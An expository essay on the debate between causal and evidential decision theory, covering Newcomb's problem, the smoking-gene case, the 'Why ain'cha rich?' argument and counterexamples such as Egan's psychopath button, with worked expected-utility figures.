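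Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms avoided this by letting the agent consider hypotheses about the chances each act would produce. If the hypotheses are K₁, K₂ and so on, then

U(A) = P(K₁) × V(A and K₁) + P(K₂) × V(A and K₂) + …

The coin case has one hypothesis, which gives the bet an even chance of losing $99 or $100, so the bet is worth −99.5. Newcomb's problem has two hypotheses, one for each column of the first table. In his 1980 version, Skyrms described the hypotheses as complete accounts of the relevant factors outside the agent's influence, because he thought statements about what would happen were too ambiguous to rely on. Lewis preferred such statements but allowed other ways to describe the hypotheses.

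In his 1981 article on causal decision theory, Lewis argued that the rival versions differed little. Armendt, who includes Howard Sobel's 1978 version, agrees that they are "in spirit very much alike". The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had worked out another in 1976, but few people read it. The similarity of these versions makes the causal theory look less like a device for getting one answer to one puzzle, although most of the people who developed them had read the same essay by Nozick.

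### The smoking gene

The superhuman predictor in Newcomb's problem is far-fetched, so causal theorists also used a case that people had once taken seriously. In the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the idea that smoking doesn't cause cancer and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. The statistician R. A. Fisher defended a hypothesis of this kind. *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) lists "Fisher's smoking gene problem" with Newcomb's problem among the best-known counterexamples to Jeffrey.

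*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a smoker who believes the tobacco companies' claim that a gene causes both smoking and cancer. She values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, and her probability of cancer is 80% if she smokes and 20% if she doesn't. On the evidential formula, smoking is worth 0.8 × −9 + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not smoking is worth 0.2 × −10 = −2, so she should quit. On the causal formula, her probability of cancer is the same whatever she does, so smoking is better by 1. According to the chapter, the companies must have expected people to reason causally, since they wanted people who believed in the gene to keep smoking.

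In his letter, Stalnaker had already considered a man who isn't sure which explanation of the correlation is right. Suppose that if smoking causes cancer, it raises the smoker's risk from 20% to 80%, and that if the gene explains the whole correlation, smoking doesn't raise the risk at all. If the probability that smoking is the cause is h, smoking adds 0.6h to the chance of cancer, which lowers expected utility by 6h, against the benefit of 1. By the causal formula, he should therefore quit if h is more than 1/6. The evidential formula gives −7 for smoking and −2 for quitting whatever h is, as long as the correlation stays the same. This is a strong point in favour of the causal theory, because most people would want to know why smokers get cancer before deciding whether to quit.

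### Which argument did the work?

Almost everyone agreed about the medical cases, which gave them an advantage over Newcomb's problem as counterexamples to Jeffrey's theory. Newcomb's problem divided people, so a two-boxer couldn't use it to refute the theory without first showing that taking both boxes is right. Someone who thinks the smoker should smoke already has a reason to doubt the evidential formula, whatever she would do in Newcomb's problem. Nozick also reasoned this way in 1969.

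But Nozick had both the medical case and the distinction between evidence and influence, and neither led immediately to a new theory. A two-boxer could then appeal to dominance, but not to expected utility as Jeffrey defined it. Stalnaker's formula removed this conflict between dominance and expected utility. The history fits well with Zappia's claim that people reject a normative theory only when they have a rival. Critics of expected utility who used Allais's and Ellsberg's examples waited more than 25 years for a developed rival, while two-boxers had a published one within nine.

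Causal decision theory attracted support before it had a representation theorem. Brad Armendt and James Joyce supplied such theorems later, according to the 2016 *Preface to this edition* of a 1982 book by the philosopher Ellery Eells. The preface, written by one of the founders of causal decision theory, adds that Savage's theory can itself be read as causal. Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, goes further and assumes that decision theorists had been causal decision theorists all along. He thinks they could not recognize this as a position until Jeffrey offered an alternative and Newcomb's problem gave a case where the two disagree. If he is right, the new formula mostly made explicit what people had taken for granted.

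Lewis called Jeffrey's theory "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical". But he gave it up because it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", which means acting to get good news about things one can't control.

### Eells's defence of the evidential theory

Eells agreed that people should take both boxes and that a believer in the gene should smoke. He denied that EDT implies otherwise.

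The gene makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke. Suppose a woman notices this desire and raises her estimated probability of cancer to 80%. Smoking would then give her no further evidence about cancer, so her estimate stays at 80% whether or not she smokes. On the evidential formula, smoking is worth −7 and not smoking −8, so she should smoke. If she notices that she has no such desire, her estimate is 20% either way, and smoking is still better by 1. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, because the desire is like a tickle she can feel.

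Some common causes produce no feeling, so Eells generalized the argument. He assumed that a rational agent's choice depends only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation. Anything else that affects her choice, such as a gene or the brain state the predictor examined, must do so through these. If she knows them, her act gives her no further evidence about the gene or the prediction.

*Metatickles and Ratificationism* describes one version in which the agent calculates, leans towards an option, and takes that leaning into account. Someone who leans towards one-boxing may become 99% sure that the million is there. She then sees that she could have the extra $1,000 as well, and starts to lean towards two-boxing. This makes her 99% sure that the box is empty, but two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more, so she has no reason to change again.

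Eells's argument needs strong assumptions about self-knowledge. It doesn't apply to a woman who doesn't know why she reaches for a cigarette, and EDT still implies, for a bad reason, that she should quit. Nozick had noticed in 1969 that the man's preference for academic life seems to be as good evidence about his father as his choice would be. To avoid this, he wanted a tendency that shows only in the decision, but he admitted he didn't see how to work out the details. So the medical cases, which almost everyone finds clear, are also the ones Eells can handle most easily.

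*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists another of his assumptions, that a choice need not always lead to the chosen act. Without it, someone who knew she had chosen two-boxing would assign one-boxing zero probability, and so could not ask what it would be evidence of. But the assumption creates a difficulty if the being can foresee slips of the hand. One-boxing by accident would then still be evidence of the million, and knowing what she had chosen would not remove the correlation.

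Eells first assumed that the effects of a common cause are independent of each other once the cause is known, which is not true of every common cause. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober dropped this assumption and based the defence on what rational deliberation is like. Other critics built mathematical models of deliberation in which self-knowledge does not remove the correlation. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger replies that self-knowledge does remove it on an adequate account of deliberation, though he calls his proposal modest.

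In *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, Sobel (1991) accepted that the defence plausibly works for ideal agents in the standard cases. But he argued that ideal followers of the two theories would still choose differently in some problems where no act dominates, and that they would hope for different things when someone else is choosing. For example, a mother may not know whether her son wants to smoke. If she values facts as news, she hopes that he doesn't smoke, because that would suggest he lacks the gene. If she values them for what they bring about, she hopes that he does, because he would enjoy it. Knowing her own mind doesn't help her, because the desire in question is her son's. This is a problem for Jeffrey's theory in particular, because it uses a single measure of value for acts and for facts that nobody in the situation can choose.

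### Real choices

The smoking gene was a false hypothesis, so people also looked for real choices with the same structure. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis found one in the prisoners' dilemma. Each of two prisoners can take $1,000 from a clear box. If a prisoner leaves it, the other receives $1,000,000 in an opaque box. Each prisoner faces the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the other's choice in place of the prediction. If you are 80% confident that your partner will choose as you do, leaving the money has an evidential value of $800,000 and taking it has one of $201,000. On the causal formula, taking it is better by $1,000.

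Spencer, in *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 essay collection with the same title, adds monetary policy and elections to the candidates for real-life Newcomb problems. Suppose a supporter loses 1 unit of utility by voting and gains 1,000 if her side wins. Her vote has one chance in 100,000 of deciding the result, so its causal benefit is only 0.01. But if she votes, people like her are probably voting too, so her estimate of her side's chances rises from 50% to 51%, which is worth 10 on the evidential formula. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, also mentions Calvinists, who believe that God decided long ago who will go to heaven and that resisting temptation is a sign of being among the saved.

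José Luis Bermúdez denies that these are Newcomb problems. He agrees that people face such choices, but he counts a choice as a Newcomb problem only if the two theories give different answers. He argues that a realistic voter can find out what there is to know about turnout and about herself before she decides. Her vote then adds no evidence, and under both theories she should stay at home. His argument is close to Eells's defence and depends on the same assumption. That assumption is plausible for someone who has thought carefully about why she votes, but less so for someone who becomes more hopeful only after going to the polls.

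The dispute matters more to evidentialists than to their opponents. As Gallow points out, what EDT recommends depends on how well others can predict the choice, while the causal theorist takes the $1,000 regardless. Even if the two theories recommended the same act in every real choice, their defenders would still disagree about why it is rationally permissible for the smoker to smoke.

### Who changed their mind

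Nozick's reversal is the clearest on record. He suggested the rule based on probabilistic independence in 1963, rejected it by 1969, and wrote in 1974 that the disease case and others like it "led me to think" that probabilistic dependence was not enough to set dominance aside. So an analogy changed his mind about a principle, several years before anyone published a causal formula. He remained dissatisfied with his treatment of Newcomb's problem, and after reading more than 650 pages of readers' letters, most of them from one-boxers, he did not think the letters had settled it.

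Stalnaker kept his first reaction and changed the formula to fit it. Lewis wrote in 1981 that he was one of those who had "concluded that we need an improved decision theory". This suggests that he had once been content with Jeffrey's, but not that he had ever been a one-boxer. According to the preface to Eells's book, most philosophers knew Jeffrey's theory in 1969, but that does not show that they accepted its advice in a case nobody had yet considered. Neither the preface nor Spohn's history names a one-boxer whom the causal theory had converted by 1981.

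Eells adopted neither the causal theory nor one-boxing. Jeffrey's formula seemed to recommend one-boxing, but he did not defend that recommendation. According to the preface, he thought the causal theory gave the right answer, and he spent years looking for a way to reach that answer without giving up the rest of his own theory.

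## The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument

One-boxers can point out that their choice pays. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers win an average of $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, a four-page article from 1981, reported that one-boxers sometimes taunted people like him with this. If two-boxers were so smart, why weren't they rich? The taunt can be set out as an argument:

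1. People who take one box can expect to leave richer than people who take both.
2. Everyone who plays wants to leave with as much money as possible.
3. When everyone wants the same thing, the rational choice is the one whose takers can expect to end up with the most of it.
4. So one-boxing is the rational choice.

Both sides accept the first two premises. They disagree about premise 3, which links average winnings to rationality.

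Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that a person's expected winnings, given that she takes an option, are the option's value on the evidential formula. If premise 3 is about expected winnings in this sense, it assumes EDT. He therefore restates the argument as an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers are consistently richer, and the best explanation is that they choose better. This version doesn't assume EDT, but two-boxers can offer a different explanation.

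Two-boxers can also accept that it pays to be a one-boxer. *Why one-box?*, a dialogue on LessWrong, separates the question of which kind of agent wins from that of which decision wins. Two-boxers agree that if you could choose your character before the predictor examined you, you should choose to be a one-boxer. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already examined you by the time you decide.

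### Riches for the irrational

Lewis argued that the "riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had likewise concluded in 1978 that if a good predictor of behaviour rewards people for being irrational, irrational people will do well. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewarded" them, because the million is in the box before they choose.

This reply assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which one-boxers deny. Lewis wanted a version they would have to accept, so he imagined a predictor who announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. But if that choice is two-boxing, the announcement makes two-boxing strong evidence of the million, so EDT recommends it. The same happens if the choice is one-boxing, so the story is inconsistent. Lewis concluded, with regret, that "it's a standoff".

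A two-boxer can therefore know before choosing that the choice she considers rational will leave her poorer than people who choose otherwise, but an evidentialist facing a single choice can't be in that position. This follows directly from her theory's formula, which ranks each choice by what people who make it can expect to get, though she may still count it as a merit of the theory.

### Unequal opportunities

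Joyce gave a fuller reply in 1999. A typical one-boxer chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while a typical two-boxer chooses between nothing and $1,000. The one-boxer ends up richer because her options are better, even though she gives up $1,000 and the two-boxer takes the most he can get.

Wells illustrates this with a game in which an observer fills the opaque box only for people with blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and makes $1,000. Blue is richer but chooses badly, since she could have had another $1,000 each time.

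But the example doesn't show that one-boxers are like Blue. Blue knows the colour of her eyes, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, and EDT tells her to take both. One-boxers think it matters that a player in Newcomb's problem doesn't know what the predictor found, and that her choice is evidence about it.

Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, agrees that a fair comparison must equalise opportunities, but he defines opportunity differently. As Spencer explains, Ahmed counts a result as an opportunity for someone if her confidence that it will happen depends on what she intends to do. Every player then has the same opportunity to get the million, because each thinks it likely if she intends to one-box and unlikely if she intends to two-box. Spencer objects that, on this definition, we could improve poor people's opportunities by deluding them into thinking that hard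 work will make them rich.

In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post about Ahmed's work, Schwarz imagines a dinner where known supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu and known supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but that is no evidence for CDT. Schwarz thinks that two people face the same choice only if everything outside their control is the same, including what is in the box in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed thinks it is enough that they have the same information. Schwarz admits that he can't defend his standard without assuming what he wants to prove, and says that Ahmed can't either.

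Two-boxers also have difficulty saying exactly what equal opportunity requires. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, the two-boxer suggests judging a choice by how much better a person would have done by choosing differently in the situations she can expect to face. This favours two-boxing, which always yields an extra $1,000. But in another game, a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors he expects the player not to open. Someone who always opens the black door wins $20 on average, and would have won $80 by opening the white one. The same is true in reverse for someone who always opens the white door, so both choices fail the test.

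In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) argues that some two-boxers did have an opportunity to get the million. He adapts a kind of example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a man called Black is ready to interfere with Jones but never needs to. Jones can press button M, which normally pays nothing, or button O, which pays $1,000. A chip in his brain can detect a pattern that always occurs before anyone decides to press M. If the chip detects it, Black resets the machine so that both buttons pay an extra million. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. According to Ahmed, Jones had an opportunity to press M but none to press it without getting the million, so he had an opportunity to get the million.

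The argument works only if Black's readiness to interfere removes an opportunity even when he does nothing. Many philosophers accept this about Frankfurt's own examples, and Ahmed says his conclusion follows if they are right. A two-boxer can object that the pattern never occurred and Black never reset the machine, so Jones would have got nothing if he had pressed M at that moment.

### Two transparent boxes

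A similar argument can be made against evidentialists if both boxes are transparent. You can already see whether the million is there, so your choice is no longer evidence about it, and EDT recommends taking the extra $1,000, as CDT does. The predictor foresees this and leaves the million out of the box for followers of either theory. People find the million only if they would leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing what both boxes contain.

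Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, calls those people insane and notes that they will foreseeably end up richest. If the people who win more on average are the rational ones, then EDT is wrong too. Some theorists accept this and design decision rules that win in all such cases, but most evidentialists want to restrict the argument.

Ahmed restricts the comparison to people who have the same evidence when they choose. Someone who sees a million and someone who sees an empty box then face different choices, so one's winnings can't be used to judge the other's. This restriction protects EDT, and it has some justification, since people have to choose on the evidence they have. But Schwarz objects that it amounts to judging each rule by its expected payoff on the agent's evidence, calculated with the probabilities that EDT uses, whereas the original argument seemed to require only counting the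 money.

### Betting on baseball

Arntzenius also looked for a case in which evidentialists would end up poorer than causal theorists. In his example, Mary bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90% of them. For each game she must choose one of two bets.

| Bet | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| On the Yankees | gain $1 | lose $2 |
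| On the Red Sox | lose $1 | gain $2 |

Before a bettor chooses between the Red Sox and the Yankees, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. If she hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet is worth $2 to her and the Yankees bet $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet costs her $1 and the Yankees bet $2. If she follows EDT, she therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal theorist who ignores the announcements and always bets on the Yankees gains an average of 70 cents a game.

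Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, reply that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets and that the example is subtly incoherent. If Mary trusts the announcement that she will win her bet and can still choose either bet, her choice seems to settle who wins the game, yet she believes it has no influence on the players.

The objection about averages is easier to check. People who bet on the Red Sox make more than those who bet on the Yankees among people told they will win, and lose less among people told they will lose. Betting on the Yankees looks better only if the two groups are combined. EDT also recommends betting on the Yankees before the announcement.

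Wells, who rejects EDT, agrees that the example fails and adds another reason. Arntzenius had assumed that the causal theorist has no idea how she will bet. If she instead knows that she always bets on the Yankees, and then hears that she will lose, she can infer that the Red Sox will win, so under CDT she should switch. A causal theorist who knows how she will bet therefore can't count on always betting on the Yankees.

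### A cheque, an invoice and a light

Wells's own example is meant to give everyone the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying doesn't change what is inside, so it seems pointless.

After the coin toss, a predictor who is almost always right predicts whether the player will pay for the box and then sets a light.

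| In the box | He predicts that she will pay | He predicts that she will take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque | on or off, by a coin toss | on |
| Invoice | off | on or off, by a coin toss |

The player can look at the light before deciding, or spend $2,000 to avoid seeing it. Suppose that an evidentialist looks and, for simplicity, that the predictor is perfect. If the light is on and she pays for the box, the predictor must have expected that, so the box contains the cheque. If she takes it for free, there is still a one-in-three chance that it contains the invoice. If the light is off and she takes the box for free, it contains the invoice, while if she pays, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the cheque. Her expected gains are as follows.

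| Light | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| On | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

She will therefore pay for the box whatever she sees. Before looking, she can predict this and thinks it a bad plan, since paying loses $2,000 on average and taking the box for free gains $1,000. So she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free, and loses an average of $1,000. A causal theorist, who gets the cheque from the coin toss just as often, looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and gains an average of $1,000.

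An evidentialist could avoid the loss by committing herself in advance to look and then take the box for free, much as McClennen's resolute agent sticks to a plan. Wells has the good reply that the causal theorist does better without any such commitment, so a lack of self-control they share can't explain why only the evidentialist loses money. The example is also harder to dismiss than the transparent boxes, because the evidentialist herself disapproves in advance of what she would do after looking.

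In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which evidentialists do worse than causal theorists with the same opportunities. He derives four possible problems from the example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well in each. His main complaint, as Weatherson explains in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), is that the two players don't face the same choice when they decide whether to look at the light, because each knows which theory she will follow afterwards and so they have different evidence.

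Weatherson answers that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where the two-boxer expects an empty box and the one-boxer expects a full one. If this difference in expectations makes a comparison unfair, the original argument is unfair too. Ahmed could reply that those expectations come from what each player intends to do now, whereas in Wells's example they come from what she will do later. But he would have to explain why only the second kind of difference makes the comparison unfair.

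### A prize that neither player can win

Weatherson offers an example that avoids this complaint. A player sees a fair coin land and then says "up" or "down". A demon, who hasn't seen the coin but has predicted the player's strategy, hears the word and guesses how the coin landed. The demon wants to guess correctly, and guesses at random if the word gives no information. The player's payoffs are:

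| Coin | Player's word | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should say "up" on heads. On tails, an evidentialist expects 44 from "down", because the demon will have predicted it and will guess correctly. She expects 34 from "up", because the demon will guess at random. So she says "down" on tails, her answer always reveals the coin, and she averages 42. A player who follows Gallow's version of causal decision theory says "up" on tails as well, so the demon learns nothing. All four results of saying "up" are then equally likely, and the player averages 127.

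The two players differ only in what they do after tails, when they have the same evidence and can no longer win the prize of 400. Yet the size of that prize determines which of them ends up richer on average. If it were less than 60, the evidentialist would do better, although neither player would have any reason to change what she does after tails. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently rely on average winnings, not that EDT is false. His reason is that the same kind of argument favours different theories in different games.

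Causal theorists can't rely on them either, even when opportunities are equal. Spencer describes a player who can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two closed boxes. If a reliable predictor expected her to take a box, he put $100 in the other one. If he expected her to take the envelope, he tossed a coin to decide which box would get the $100. If she thinks each box equally likely to hold the money, CDT values either box at $50 and rejects the envelope. People who take the envelope always get $40. People who take a box almost always get nothing, and they can't complain that the predictor gave them worse opportunities, because one of the boxes always contains $100.

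### *Newcomb University*

Elga's *Newcomb University* (2020) turns the dispute into a short play. Professor Causey shows a potential donor, Ms Neutra, around his laboratory and keeps putting his finger in electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts that they will, it shocks them either way, but slightly less if they touch it. If it predicts that they won't, it plays a pleasant melody if they touch it and does nothing otherwise. Touching the outlet is therefore better whatever it has predicted. Yet Causey gets shocked every time, while children, cats and new students walk past unharmed, and nobody has ever heard the melody.

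The next week, Neutra visits Professor Evidentia, who prepares to shock her with a stun gun. A device has already predicted whether Evidentia would do this, and it gave Neutra twenty shocks the week before if it predicted that she wouldn't. Shocking Neutra now is strong evidence that she will have had one shock in total instead of twenty, so Evidentia considers it the kind thing to do. Neutra remembers whether she was shocked last week and tries to tell Evidentia, who puts her fingers in her ears. If Evidentia knew, she would see no point in using the stun gun, and the device would have predicted that.

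Neutra thinks both professors are mad. The professors answer that their choices have the same structure, so anyone who wants Causey to leave the outlets alone should also want Evidentia to fire. Causey's half of the play is the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument with shocks instead of money. Evidentia's half makes one-boxing look as foolish as two-boxing.

Elga thinks the details mislead us in at least one of the cases, and he doesn't conclude that both theories are wrong. For instance, Causey's outlets look ordinary, and we may not fully believe his account of how they work. Elga therefore asks defenders of each theory to argue for their own choice and to explain why the opposite one is so tempting.

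### Did the argument change anyone's mind?

Schwarz, a two-boxer, grants that the one-boxers' record has some intuitive appeal. According to Schwarz, Ahmed, a one-boxer, agrees that taking both boxes would pay more whatever is in the opaque one. Neither has changed sides as a result.

None of the philosophers in this exchange reports becoming a one-boxer because one-boxers are richer. Spohn did move from two-boxing to one-boxing, but he defends his new position as a causal decision theorist. After presenting his example with the light, Wells writes "I say goodbye to evidential decision theory", which sounds like a change of mind, though he doesn't say he ever held the theory. If he did, he was persuaded by the version of the argument turned against evidential decision theory, not by the original.

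The closest thing to an example of this argument changing someone's mind is a LessWrong post, *Newcomb's Problem: A problem for Causal Decision Theories*. Its author had long thought that two-boxing was the only rational choice, and took the problem as proof that irrationality sometimes pays. The author became a one-boxer after deciding that "I'd been asking the wrong question". But the author already knew that one-boxers end up richer, so the winnings alone can't have changed their mind.

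## Counterexamples to causal decision theory

Two-boxers can say that one-boxers end up richer only because the predictor rewards a bad choice. That answer doesn't help in cases where causal decision theory gives advice that many two-boxers dislike. Gibbard and Harper described the first such case in their 1978 article defending the theory.

### Death in Damascus

In an old story, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised because their appointment was in Aleppo.

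Gibbard and Harper add that the man knows Death works from an appointment book, which names a city for the next day based on reliable predictions made weeks earlier. He will die if and only if he is in that city. Suppose he values surviving at 100 and dying at 0, and the book is right 90% of the time. If he thinks there is a 60% chance that the book names Damascus, CDT values going to Aleppo at 60 and staying at 40. But once he expects to go to Aleppo, he becomes 90% sure that the book names Aleppo, so staying is worth 90 and going is worth 10. If he then expects to stay, the values switch again. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, two-boxing still looks better to someone who expects to two-box.

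Causal decision theory gives unstable advice here, but EDT does no better, since it values each city at 10. If the man could toss a coin that Death couldn't foresee, he would have an even chance of surviving. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, mentions a version in which Death would know about the toss and find the man wherever he went.

### The psychopath button

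The philosopher Andy Egan found unstable decisions in which one option seems clearly right. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, which he drafted in 2005 and published in 2007, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths but would much rather live among them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

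Egan gave no numbers for this case. Suppose that dying is worth −100 to Paul, a world without psychopaths is worth 10, and leaving things as they are is worth 0. He thinks there is a 5% chance that he is a psychopath, but a 90% chance given that he presses. The causal value of pressing is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5,

while its value given that he presses is

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89.

According to CDT, Paul should press the button, although doing so would leave him 90% sure that he was about to die. According to EDT, which uses that 90% figure, he should not. Egan reports that nearly everyone finds pressing irrational. The numbers are consistent only if Paul thinks he probably won't press. If he gave pressing a 20% chance, for example, he would have to give himself at least an 18% chance of being a psychopath.

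Egan blames the feature of CDT that gave the right answer about smoking. The smoker holds her belief about the gene fixed while she compares her options, which does no harm because smoking is better by the same amount whether or not she has the gene. Paul likewise holds fixed his belief that he is probably not a psychopath, but pressing the button will kill him if he is one and improve his life if he isn't.

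Egan also used cases of foreknowledge. If an infallible oracle says that a rabid dog will bite you, the sensible response is to get vaccinated and wear thick clothes. CDT can recommend poisoning the neighbours' dogs, if you think that would ordinarily prevent a bite. *Decision and foreknowledge* quotes Lewis's earlier remark that such cases are "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems", but argues that a careful version of CDT can handle them. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, finds a conflict within Lewis's own views. Lewis thought that someone with a reliable crystal ball should trust it over the known chances, and Price argues that in some decisions this amounts to following EDT.

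### Waiting for beliefs to settle

Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, replies that CDT does not tell Paul to press straight away. He compares an agent who follows Egan's reading of the theory to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the one lying face down in front of her. She can work out the odds without looking, but she shouldn't act on them when looking is free. Paul also has free information, because noticing that pressing looks best should make him think it more likely that he will press, and so more likely that he is a psychopath.

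Pressing is worth 10 − 110p to Paul, where p is his probability of being a psychopath, so the two options are equally good when p is 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose he starts with a 5% probability of pressing. His other probabilities imply that he has only about a 0.5% chance of being a psychopath if he doesn't press. As he deliberates, his probability of pressing rises to about 9.6%. At that point p is 1/11, and he has no reason to change his mind further.

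Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation in this way in 1982. Arntzenius and Joyce both used his model to answer Egan, but they disagreed about what it requires. Arntzenius says an ideally rational person is always at the point where her beliefs have settled. Joyce says she should reach that point before acting, if further deliberation has no downside. Armendt requires neither, and says Paul should do whatever looks best on the beliefs he has when he stops deliberating. Armendt thinks Egan takes CDT's advice from before Paul learned anything and applies it after Paul's beliefs have changed.

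Joyce and Armendt also doubt the intuition that Paul must refrain. Joyce suggests that it may come from how Egan frames the choice and from people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Armendt thinks it more likely that people imagine Paul becoming confident that he will press, see that pressing now looks terrible, and stop there. If they then imagined him confident that he would refrain, pressing would look good again. This may explain the intuition without removing it. Once Paul's deliberation settles, CDT permits him to press, and if he does, he still has a 90% chance of dying. Joyce accepts that a rational person can choose something she knows she will regret, but someone who shares Egan's intuition wants a theory that forbids pressing.

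Schwarz raises a different problem, in which Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister will kill the man at once if he ends up unsure what he will do. He should commit to one of the cities, even though he will then wish he had picked the other, because waiting for his beliefs to settle would kill him.

### Accepting the advice

Timothy Luke Williamson defended CDT's verdict that Paul should press the button in 2019. On Paul's present evidence, pressing will very probably rid the world of psychopaths and leave him unharmed, and it can't turn him into a psychopath. If he refrains because pressing would be bad news, he seems to reason as one-boxers do. Ahmed, who rejects CDT and so had no interest in protecting it, argues along similar lines in *Smokers and psychos* (2010) that Egan's cases refute CDT only if Newcomb's problem already does.

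But a two-boxer can consistently refuse to press. If she learns that she is going to take both boxes, she still wants to take them, while Paul would want to stop if he learned that he was going to press. Two-boxers who find the opaque box empty can also excuse being poor by pointing out that they could not have had the million. People like Paul have no such excuse, because nine out of ten who press will die, and each of those who die could have lived by leaving the button alone.

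### New theories that take both boxes

An obvious repair is to work out what would happen if Paul pressed using the beliefs he would have after learning that he had pressed. In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco shows that on standard assumptions this turns CDT into EDT. If someone performs an act, the claim that a result would follow from it is true exactly when the result does follow. Given that she acts, the claim and the result therefore have the same probability. In Newcomb's problem, the repaired theory values one-boxing at $990,000 and recommends it.

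Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory (2013) avoids this result by first comparing the options within each state. The benchmark for a state is the average value of the options in it, and each option's score is its value minus the benchmark. The theory then weights the scores by how likely the state is given the act.

| | Paul is a psychopath (benchmark −50) | He is not (benchmark 5) | Weighted score |
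|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −50 | 5 | −44.5 |
| Don't press | 50 | −5 | −4.7 |

Paul should therefore not press the button. In both states of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing pays $500 more than the benchmark and one-boxing pays $500 less, so the theory recommends two-boxing however accurate the predictor is.

The weakness of this method is that an option nobody would take can change the answer. Imagine that Paul also has a second button, which does nothing unless he is a psychopath, in which case it causes a disaster worth −1,000 to him. Pressing it is never better than doing nothing, but its presence lowers the benchmark for the state in which he is a psychopath to about −367, so dying from the first button now counts as 267 above average. The first button's weighted score rises to about 241, while doing nothing scores about −1.4, so under the theory Paul should press the first button. A defender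 can leave hopeless options out of the benchmark, but needs a principled way to identify them.

Theories published by Gallow in 2020 and David James Barnett in 2022 use a different kind of comparison, based on how much better Paul will think the other option would have been. The difference is 89 if he presses and only about 9.4 if he refrains, so on both theories he should refrain. Abelard Podgorski's tournament theory compares options in pairs. Spencer argued in 2021 that a rational person maximises different quantities in different kinds of decision. All four philosophers wanted to keep two-boxing while avoiding Egan's problem, and their theories differ most when there are more than two options.

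### Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

Ahmed's own counterexamples, from 2013 and 2014, concern people who believe that the past and the laws of nature determine everything they do. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives a version in which you bet by raising your arm or keeping it down. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together guarantee that you will keep your arm down.

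| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

CDT recommends raising your arm because you can't influence the past or the laws of nature, and raising it pays $9 more whether P is true or false. But P is false if you raise your arm, so you lose $1, and true if you keep it down, so you win $1. *Causal Decision Theory is false* calls the theory refuted because it recommends a bet you are certain to lose over one you are certain to win.

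In another case, you must say whether a deterministic theory of physics is true. You are confident that it is, and you want only to be right. Many versions of CDT consider what would happen if you acted differently and the past stayed the same. With the same past, at least one of your two possible answers would break the theory's laws. If affirming the theory would be correct, then denying it would break those laws, so the denial would be correct too. On these versions of CDT, denying the theory therefore scores at least as well as affirming it, however strong your evidence for it is.

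In *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022), Elga proved that causal theorists can't deal with both kinds of case by giving a better account of "what would happen". Let D be the claim that a certain deterministic theory is true, and suppose you think D more likely than not. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with that theory, guarantees that you will raise your hand now.

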